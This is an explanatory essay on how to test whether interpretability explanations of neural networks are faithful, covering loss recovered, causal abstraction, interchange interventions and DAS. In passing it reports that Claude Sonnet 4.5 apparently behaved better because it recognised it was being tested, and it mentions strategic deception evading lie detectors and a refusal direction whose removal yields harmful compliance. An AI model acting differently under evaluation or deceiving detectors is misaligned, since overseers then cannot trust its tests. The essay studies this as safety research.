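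Researchers apply a similar test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the models that rebuild an activation from a few active components. To test one on a language model, a researcher puts the rebuilt activation in place of the original, lets the remaining layers run, and measures the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered:

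(L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original).

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the rebuilt activation, and L_ablated is its loss when the researcher removes the activation, for instance by zeroing it. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.1 and 10. The SAE then recovers 98.6% of the loss. If the researcher instead substitutes an average activation and the loss rises only to 5, the same SAE recovers 95% because the baseline is different.

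Loss recovered is a looser test than minimal fidelity because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not how closely its predictions match those it made before the replacement. An SAE could improve some predictions and worsen others without changing the average loss.

The third use is for *circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that, according to a researcher, carries out some task. The researcher switches off everything outside the circuit, usually by fixing those parts at constant or average values, and measures how well the task still goes. If m is the measure of performance, a common score is

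(m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(network) − m(ablated)),

where m(ablated) is the performance with the circuit switched off as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network on average. The average can hide a lot. If the network scores 4 on each of two inputs and the circuit scores 2 and 6, the circuit gets a perfect score without matching the network on either.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja make two objections to tests that delete concepts from an activation. No replacement value is certain to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the altered activation may be unlike any that natural inputs produce, which can make later layers behave unpredictably. They discuss explanations of image classifiers, but both objections also apply to switching off parts of a circuit.

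### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

The three-digit network shows the weakness of this standard. An account on which the network first adds b and c and then adds a gives the right output for all 64 inputs, so it passes with ε = 0. But the account is false, because the network has already combined a and b before c arrives. Testing more inputs could not expose the mistake, because these 64 are the only possible inputs.

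The same thing happened in an experiment with networks trained to compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The networks had only a handful of neurons, so the researchers could list every possible *subcircuit*, meaning every way of keeping some neurons and connections and deleting the rest. Several subcircuits with different wiring reproduced the full network's answers on all four inputs.

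They then looked for inputs that would separate the candidates. Adding noise made all the subcircuits disagree with the full network some of the time, but it did not clearly favour either of the two best. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not clearly favour one either.

When the researchers trained the network without noise, the tests separated the leading candidates, but inconsistently. One subcircuit did better with noise and another did better far from the training data. The network had never learned a definite rule for those inputs, so agreement with it there was poor evidence of a shared mechanism. If a complete search of such a small network cannot find the right subcircuit for XOR from outputs alone, there is little reason to expect a partial search to do better in a language model.

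*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. It finds that a stand-in can match its target's predictions, or even its mechanisms, without relying on the same parts of the input. It recommends validating a stand-in at the level of the planned analysis.

The tool that produces an explanation can also introduce the wrong mechanism. An SAE reconstructs an activation, while a *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from its input, again using only a few active components, which gives a simpler version of the layer's computation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a small case in which the simpler version predicts the outputs accurately but uses a different mechanism from the layer's.

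The layer in his example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Writing ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the layer computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for each number separately. On random data, the transcoder found almost exactly these components. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the transcoder's training data, about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a new component that became active at p and produced p as its output. The layer has no special treatment of p, so anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised something that only the transcoder had memorised.

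According to Olah, two conditions are necessary for this:

- The transcoder's training data must contain a repeated input.
- The training must penalise the transcoder for using many components at once.

The penalty favours memorising because the memorised solution needs only one active component to handle p, while a solution that doesn't memorise needs three, one for each 1. When Olah varied both conditions, their product controlled whether memorising components formed.

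A simplified version of the memorised component adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, replaces a negative result with zero, and puts the result in each of the first three places of the output. For p this gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the component alone returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it wrongly makes each output depend on all three inputs. A test on the training data would barely detect this error, because p comes up so often and the component's answer for p is right.

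Olah's proposed remedy builds on this difference by penalising any mismatch between the transcoder's *Jacobian* and the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised component, though the components for the first three numbers stayed slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real networks, because they seem to spread each feature over neurons that also represent other features. This overlap blurs the Jacobian in ways that an explanation should probably ignore.

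Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it does not establish how often real transcoders memorise. But web text contains many repeated passages, and researchers train transcoders to use few components, so both conditions are easy to meet. Olah also notes that a transcoder has much less room to use a different method from the network's than a surrogate that only has to match the final output, because the transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to give the right result after each.

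### Scores that random explanations can pass

In each of those cases, the explanation's score came from matching the network's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) found that a score can be high even when the explanation contributes almost nothing to it.

They examined methods that explain an image classifier through *concepts*. Such a method finds directions in the classifier's activations, which a person might recognise as "wheel" or "fur", and scores how important each one is for each class. Measuring fidelity requires a rule that turns the concepts back into an output, and earlier studies had used powerful rules. The measure introduced with a method called ICE rebuilds the whole activation from the concepts and passes it through the classifier's own final layer. The measure introduced with ConceptSHAP first trains an extra neural network, with about a million parameters, to do the rebuilding.

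Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results, with no parameters to train. They argue that the rule should be this simple because it represents the mental work a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also count errors across all classes instead of only the predicted or correct one. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's class probabilities and the explanation's, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

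To compare the measures, they needed explanations of known quality. They started with a perfect one, made from the weights of the classifier's final layer. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. Any sensible measure should give these explanations steadily worse scores.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP measure: same top class | ICE measure: same top class | SURF: same top class | SURF: probability error |
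|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The ConceptSHAP measure, when used with its original training method, scored completely random concepts far higher than perfect ones. This is probably because random directions still preserve much of the information about the activation, and the extra network learned to extract it. Flexible probes memorise random tags in much the same way. The ICE measure penalised random concepts, but it could not detect random importances because its rule never uses the importances.

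The SURF columns also show that agreement on the top class can be weak evidence of fidelity. With random importances, the explanation's top class matched the classifier's 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

The same gap appeared when Kumar and Ahuja tested seven existing methods on photographs of objects. ICE's explanations agreed with the classifier's top class 98.9% of the time but had a probability error of 0.628. Explanations from an SAE had the lowest error, 0.195, although two other methods agreed with the top class slightly more often. For a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's explanations differed from the model's estimates by an average of 3.67 years.

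These results are relevant to loss recovered, which has the same form as the ICE measure. The SAE reconstructs the activation and the network's remaining layers compute the output from it, so the rule r consists of all those layers. A high score is evidence that the SAE's components preserve the information those layers need, but not that a person could predict what the network will do from the components' labels.

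SURF still tests outputs. It works well on a classifier's final layer because only one linear step remains, which leaves a linear rule little room to get the right answer in a different way. Kumar and Ahuja say that it does not apply to earlier layers, where the path from concepts to output is non-linear. Most explanations of internal representations are about those earlier layers.

### Useful without being exact

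The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law predicts pressure well under ordinary conditions, and physicists know roughly when it becomes inaccurate. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) observes that scientists have not historically demanded strict truth and that they commonly use deliberate distortions, or *idealisations*. She denies that explanations of AI systems are worthless because they are false in places, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

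The threshold explanation could qualify as an idealisation if its author states its limits. When it gives yes, the network always does too. When it gives no, it is right in 44 of 52 cases, and never wrong if c is 2. A person can remember and apply this, and use the exact sum when the limits matter.

The memorised component in Olah's transcoder is not an acceptable idealisation. Nobody chose that distortion for the sake of simplicity, and a reader who didn't know about it could not allow for it. An idealisation is acceptable largely because someone knows what it leaves out, and knowing that requires some evidence about the mechanism beyond matching outputs.

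Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a related case for explanations fitted to a model after training. He argues that they can produce real scientific understanding if scientists acknowledge that they are approximations and test what they suggest. For example, an explanation of a medical model might suggest that a certain protein matters in a disease, which a laboratory could then test. But Oh is mainly defending a way of learning about the disease. He says that interpretability, which aims at factual explanations of a model's behaviour, may have to meet a stricter standard of truth. His defence therefore gives little support to an auditor who is studying the model itself.

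Other researchers have stopped treating closeness to the network as the main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now judges methods by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal. One such task is discovering an objective that other researchers have hidden in a model. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published on 1 December.

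One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as loss recovered at a given level of sparsity, and came to doubt that it was learning much. A perfect score would have been valuable but looked unrealistic, and nobody could say what a lower but still imperfect error would let people do. Testing SAEs on tasks gave clearer results. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE components to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

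Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a highly incomplete understanding of the model. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

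How far these defences reach depends on what somebody wants from an explanation.

Minimal fidelity is close to the right standard for predicting ordinary behaviour, provided that D resembles the inputs the network will receive. Someone who wants to predict how the three-digit network will answer most questions loses little by using the threshold explanation.

Explanations used for discovery need less fidelity. If an explanation suggests something unexpected and a later experiment confirms it, the explanation was useful even if it was wrong about much else. Steering a model towards better behaviour also requires less fidelity, since researchers can measure whether the behaviour changed. They may still be wrong about why it changed, which could mislead them about the next model.

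Ruling something out is much harder. Suppose a yes from the three-digit network set off a dangerous action. The threshold explanation agrees with the network on 87.5% of inputs, but it misses 8 of the 20 dangerous ones. An auditor can learn little about rare cases from an average error rate, and D itself may be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently under test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks have this weakness too. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a badly designed benchmark but fail against strategic deception.

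Explaining a particular decision also requires more than matching outputs. When a US lender refuses credit, it has to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of the rules, which says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A surrogate might predict every refusal correctly from postcodes when the lender's model used incomes. It would have perfect fidelity on past applications, but a notice based on it would give applicants the wrong reason.

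The pragmatic programme goes beyond matching outputs, because Google DeepMind also counts predicting the result of an intervention as a proxy task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. A successful prediction of this kind is evidence about the mechanism, which puts it closer to step-level faithfulness.

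One reader objects to this shift in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that asking for a visible route to impact steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The objection has some merit here, because a correct account of a network's mechanism might bring no advantage on any task researchers can currently set. But it doesn't help researchers establish which accounts are correct, and the team had complained that approximation error failed to do that.

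### Criteria that disagree

People who agree to judge explanations by outputs can still disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a rival to the threshold explanation counts a + b as high from 3 upwards instead of 4, and again gives yes when a + b is high and c is at least 2. Both explanations disagree with the network on 8 of the 64 inputs, so they are equal by overall agreement. But the rival correctly predicts 16 of the network's 20 yeses and adds 4 false ones, while the original correctly predicts 12 and adds none. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing yeses should prefer the rival, while someone who needs every predicted yes to be right should prefer the original.

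The three published criteria that Shanklin and colleagues proved to conflict raise the same problem, because all three depend only on the model's outputs. They apply to explanations that score the importance of each input feature, not to explanations of activations. Sufficiency measures how far the model's output falls when only the most important features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are deleted. The third, *infidelity*, measures how badly the importance scores predict the change in the output when someone alters the input.

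Their proof uses a model with four features, which gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing just one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three explanations, taking the two features with the highest numbers as the important ones:

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
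|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. The explanation with importances 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features drops the score from 20 to 1, even though removing just one of the other two, feature 3 or feature 4, has little effect.

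Shanklin and colleagues identify three kinds of choice behind such conflicts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output should count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Every figure in their example is exact, so running the model on more inputs would not show which of the three explanations is most faithful.

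## Matching the network's internal steps

The explanation that the three-digit network adds b and c first is false, but comparing outputs cannot rule it out. A researcher has to compare the explanation's steps with the network's, and must first decide how a step such as "the sum is 4" could match a vector of numbers.

### An explanation inside the network

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful to a model over a data distribution D to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer, for inputs from D.

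The definition rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This *ur-explanation*, as they call it, consists of the computations the network performs over its learned representations. If they are right, researchers can discover it and can be mistaken about it. Otherwise, "these two circuits are equivalent" can only be a statement about statistics of behaviour.

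Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the claim with an argument that philosophers use to defend scientific theories. A theory that makes accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. They apply this reasoning twice. Networks predict unseen data very well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. And if an explanation predicts a network's activations well at every layer, and those activations pass causal tests for being representations, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

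The second application is more convincing because it depends on predictions about the network itself. The first supports only the claim that some structure exists, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised certain answers or may rely on a set of faulty rules of thumb. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow, because two different explanations could both predict the activations well without a miracle.

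Their programme also assumes that people can understand what they extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such a system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle, but they say that reverse-engineering networks is intractable without it. If it fails, there may still be a fact about which explanations are faithful, but no faithful explanation will be short enough to read.

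Applying the definition requires a way to translate between the explanation's values and the network's states. The exact-sum explanation, for example, gives a number from 0 to 6, while the network has a vector. Comparing states on ordinary inputs is also too weak a test, because a state can match a value that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the state and see what effect that has.

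### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction fills both gaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set it out in general form. It has four ingredients:

- The *low-level model*, L, is the network, described as a set of variables (its inputs, activations and outputs) with a mechanism that computes each variable from others.
- The *high-level model*, H, is the explanation, described in the same way. For the exact-sum explanation, the variables are a, b, c, the sum S and the answer. The mechanisms are S = a + b and "yes if S + c is at least 6".
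- The *map on states*, τ, translates the values of the network's variables into values of the explanation's variables. It extends the explanation map from one activation to the whole network.
- The *map on interventions*, ω, translates a change to the network into a change to the explanation. "Set the hidden state to h(3, 3)" becomes "set S to 6".

Write L_i for the network under an intervention i, and Solve for the values that all the variables take once the model has run. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if

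τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers.

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the explanation. Both routes must give the same result, in which case mathematicians say that the diagram of the two routes *commutes*. This requirement is the structure-preserving condition from the definition of a world model, with interventions as the operations to preserve.

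ω need not cover every intervention. A researcher could set the hidden state to a vector that no pair of digits produces, and the exact-sum explanation would have no counterpart for it. Geiger and colleagues leave the maps undefined in such cases. They first assign each variable of the explanation its own group of variables in the network, ignoring any that are left over. To build τ for a group, they run the network on each input, record the activation, and pair it with the value that the explanation gives for the same input.

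If two inputs produce the same activation but the explanation gives them different values, no τ exists and the explanation is not an abstraction of the network under that assignment. The account that adds b and c first fails for this reason. It requires the network to keep a and b separate until c arrives, so b must be recoverable from the hidden state. But in the simplest version of the network, (0, 3) and (3, 0) leave the same hidden state because they have the same sum, so no function of that state can return 3 for b in the first case and 0 in the second.

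### One swap, worked through

Researchers mostly test the commuting condition with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the *base*, and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input, the *source*.

Suppose the base input is 3, 1, 1. Its total is 5, so the network answers no. The source input is 3, 3, 2, which totals 8, so the network answers yes. The researcher runs the network on the base and, after it has read the 3 and the 1, replaces its hidden state with the one from the source run after 3, 3. The network then reads the base's last digit, computes 6 + 1 = 7 and answers yes.

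| | Base, before the swap | Base, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 + 1 = 5, no | 6 + 1 = 7, yes |
| Exact-sum explanation | 4 + 1 = 5, no | 6 + 1 = 7, yes |
| Threshold explanation | high, c = 1, no | high, c = 1, no |

The threshold explanation is right about both the base and the source. But it counts sums of 4 and 6 both as "high", so it predicts that the swap won't change the network's answer. The answer does change, as the exact-sum explanation predicts, so this one swap refutes the claim that the threshold explanation is exact.

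The swap was unnecessary for this network. The hidden state is all the network keeps of the first two digits, so replacing it has the same effect as running 3, 3, 1, one of the eight inputs where the threshold explanation was already wrong. Swaps are more informative when the researcher replaces one part of a larger state and leaves the rest alone.

In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results, and they built a small network by hand to follow it. In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is false. Copying in the values of only the four neurons assigned to the first pair, from a source input that begins square, triangle, changes the answer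 to true because now neither pair matches. The swap tests whether those four neurons carry the result for the first pair and nothing about the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Geiger and colleagues confirmed by computer that the condition holds for every intervention that ω covers.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers report how often it holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output:

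IIA = E[1(out(L_i) = out(H_ω(i)))], for i drawn from P.

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, and P is a probability distribution over swaps. If every base serves as its own source, the swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs, so minimal fidelity is a special case of IIA.

The three-digit network has 64 bases and 16 source pairs, which makes 1,024 possible swaps of the hidden state. The exact-sum explanation is right about all of them, and the threshold explanation is right about 896, or 87.5%. If P contains only bases with c = 2, the threshold explanation is also right every time, so an IIA means little unless the researcher reports which swaps produced it.

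IIA is also weaker than the commuting condition, because it checks only the final output after each swap. The commuting condition also requires every intermediate variable to match.

### Learning which part to swap

In the example with shapes, Geiger and colleagues knew which neurons to swap because they had designed the network. In a trained network, a variable is usually spread across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two middle neurons represent the inputs as a point in the plane, rotated by 20 degrees. Each neuron therefore mixes both inputs, so swapping either neuron disturbs both. After the point is rotated back by 20 degrees, each coordinate is one input, and a researcher can swap one without disturbing the other.

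*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. It looks for a *subspace*, a small set of k perpendicular directions in the space of activations, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The columns of P are the k directions, each of length 1, and PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. To train P, the researcher chooses an algorithm and a variable within it, such as S, and makes many swaps. For each swap, the algorithm supplies the output the network should give, and training adjusts P to make that output more likely. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applies DAS to a language model's reasoning about cyclic concepts, uses cross-entropy loss for this. Training changes only the alignment, not the network or the algorithm, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains. The researcher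 usually has to find k by trial and error, according to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

Geiger and colleagues report applying DAS to a network that they had trained, rather than designed, to compare pairs of shapes. The network's weights did not reveal how it worked, but DAS found a rotation under which the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The restriction to rotations matters, because a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with any network.

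### A swap through a dormant pathway

DAS searches for a subspace where swapping activations has the right effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can work even if the network had not used that subspace.

Their argument uses only two directions. The *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later layers. The *dormant* direction would affect later layers if it changed, but it has the same value for both inputs. Neither explains the network's behaviour on these inputs, yet DAS can still choose a direction halfway between them.

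Suppose the activation has two coordinates, the disconnected one and then the dormant one, and the output depends only on the second. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0). Swapping the whole activation turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0). The second coordinate is still 0, so the output stays the same. Now swap only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2, so the new activation is

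(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The dormant coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, which changes the output, but the difference between the inputs came from the disconnected coordinate. A researcher would mistakenly conclude from this result that v carries the variable.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model on a standard task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Swapping that direction scored 46.7% on the measure of effect, while swapping the layer's entire activation scored −8% (recounted in Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*).

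Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion should be common. They expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer that lies between two parts of a network that pass a feature to each other. They also connect the illusion to fact editing. Other researchers had found that small changes to a layer's weights could alter a fact in a model's output whether or not the layer seemed to store it, and opening a dormant pathway would explain this.

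They don't reject DAS. They used it on the same task to find a direction that did encode the positions of the names, then confirmed that direction's role with further experiments on the mechanism. This direction was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. They think swaps there are less prone to the illusion.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, who helped develop DAS, and colleagues dispute the claim that these effects come from a dormant pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), they also dispute how common the problem is in practice.

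The numerical example can also be interpreted using v and the perpendicular diagonal, w = (1, −1)/√2. The activations along both directions differ between the inputs and affect the output, but their effects cancel. Swapping v alone raises the output coordinate by 1, swapping w alone lowers it by 1, and swapping both leaves it unchanged. In this description, v does carry the variable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they think it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of directions that cancel perfectly. Under either description, the layer as a whole makes no difference to the output, and an explanation that gives v an important role without mentioning this is misleading.

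### Comparing a swap with its controls

Swapping the whole state requires no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference for every learned swap. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction, as w does in the example.

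Swapping a learned part of a network's state often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective, since cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one test, they used six small language models to classify film reviews and swapped a single learned direction in the last state before the output. This moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS came close to that effect across fourteen models.

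IIA can fail to show the excess because it records only whether the answer changed. If swapping the whole state already changes the answer, a swap that has three times the effect gets the same score.

Another control tests whether the effect depends on the variable at all. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the strongest case, a direction in the model's activations recovered which option the expert had named (R² of 0.95), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. Comparison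 with the random direction alone would not have revealed this. Hewitt and Liang designed similar control tasks for probes.

### States the network never produces

The network in the dormant-pathway example doesn't produce the state (0, 1) for either of its two inputs. Partial swaps can easily create such states. For example, if a network encodes a variable as a point on a half circle, copying only one of the two coordinates from another input can move the state off the half circle, as steering in a straight line does.

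The commuting condition doesn't exclude these cases. Each half of the new state comes from a real input, so τ can be defined on the half the researcher swapped, even if the two halves never occur together.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far activations diverge from natural ones under three common methods: DAS, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and shifting them along the average difference between two groups. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other, even when the network behaved as intended. Some of this divergence is harmless, for instance if later layers ignore it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* therefore tests detectors on interventions whose harmfulness is already known. Causal scrubbing limits the divergence by using activations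 from other real inputs.

These results weaken the evidence from successful swaps more than from failed ones, but only when the swap was learned. Training the swap can find an unnatural state that happens to give the right output. If the swap wasn't learned, an unnatural state is more likely to garble the output than to produce the exact answer the explanation predicted.

### Putting a guarantee on the score

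Even a well-designed swap test covers only a sample. Researchers also tend to look at results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or search for failures, and these habits can all distort the reported score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) presents a statistical method that accounts for these habits.

The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π. Each test gives a disagreement Z between 0 and 1, and fidelity is

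F = 1 − E[Z], for inputs from D and interventions from Π.

If Z is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match, F is the IIA. With n tests, where the researcher fixed n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.030. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that hold for every n at once. The simplest kind costs a good deal of precision, and the margin at 2,000 tests grows to about 0.070.

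A second kind recovers most of the loss by treating the test as a series of bets. For each possible value m of the average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is different. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little.

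Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The "explanations" were smaller networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. For each test, Asiaee took two images, chose each retained unit with probability p, copied the chosen units from one image's run into the other's, and did the same in the smaller network. These are the results with 256 units:

| How the smaller network was made | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Tests to certify F ≥ 0.90 at p = 0.1, Hoeffding | The same, betting |
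|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units with learned maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

The betting method needed far fewer tests, but the choice of p mattered more than anything else. The best of these networks has a fidelity of 0.990 when a tenth of its units change and 0.689 when half do. Both figures are correct, so the explanation has no single fidelity.

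A researcher can search for failures by mixing targeted interventions with ordinary ones from Π. The method then gives less weight to the types of intervention that the targeting made more common, so the result still describes Π. Adding targeted interventions helps to find failures, but it can slow certification. For the network in the first row, it raised the number of tests from 64 to 131.

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The score was the share of normal behaviour recovered by restoring a circuit's activations in a run on a corrupted prompt. All the circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with betting. Certifying a score of at least 0.90 took 102 tests for the full circuit of 13 heads and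 110 for the circuit of 3. Because the scores hardly differ between 3 heads and 13, they give little basis for choosing the better explanation, however precisely they are measured. Asiaee also caps the score at 1, so a circuit that overshoots normal behaviour counts as a perfect recovery.

Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate but cannot establish that the score captures the mechanism, so it would certify a dormant pathway as readily as a real one.

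### Faithfulness part by part

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the problem of dividing the network into parts worth explaining. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, to separate a model's wiring (its parts and their connections) from the functions the parts compute. The parts need not be layers or neurons, since a single computation may span several layers.

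Gauderis and colleagues then require that the explanation of each part be enough to reconstruct the function that the part computes, to within a tolerance ε. The description "a mathematical function" is true of any part, but it fails because nobody could reconstruct anything from it. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. If they measure the reconstruction error on natural data, faithfulness covers ordinary behaviour, and if they measure it under interventions, faithfulness also covers causal behaviour.

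Unlike IIA, the definition doesn't let an explanation make up for a mistake about one part with an opposite mistake about another. Gauderis and colleagues say that explaining every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when ε is zero, but with any tolerance, small errors in the parts can greatly affect the behaviour of the whole. For example, an explanation that reconstructs a + b to within 1 can give the wrong answer whenever the three digits total 5 or 6, which happens for 22 of the 64 inputs.

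## Why many different explanations can pass the same test

Every test of a network's internal steps depends on a translation, τ, between the network's states and the explanation's values. In the three-digit network, the exact-sum explanation passes all 1,024 swaps because τ assigns the right sum to each hidden state. But researchers choose τ, or train it until the score is high. If they can choose any τ, even a perfect score can be worthless as evidence for the explanation.

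### Finding a computation in a rock

Philosophers ran into this problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, early answers required only a mapping under which the sequence of physical states matches the sequence of computational states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected, in their *triviality arguments*, that if we allow any mapping, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

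A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through four slightly different states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. A blinking light goes on, off, on, off. If we map r₁ and r₃ to "on" and r₂ and r₄ to "off", the rock implements the light's program exactly. We can do the same for a longer program by mapping more states.

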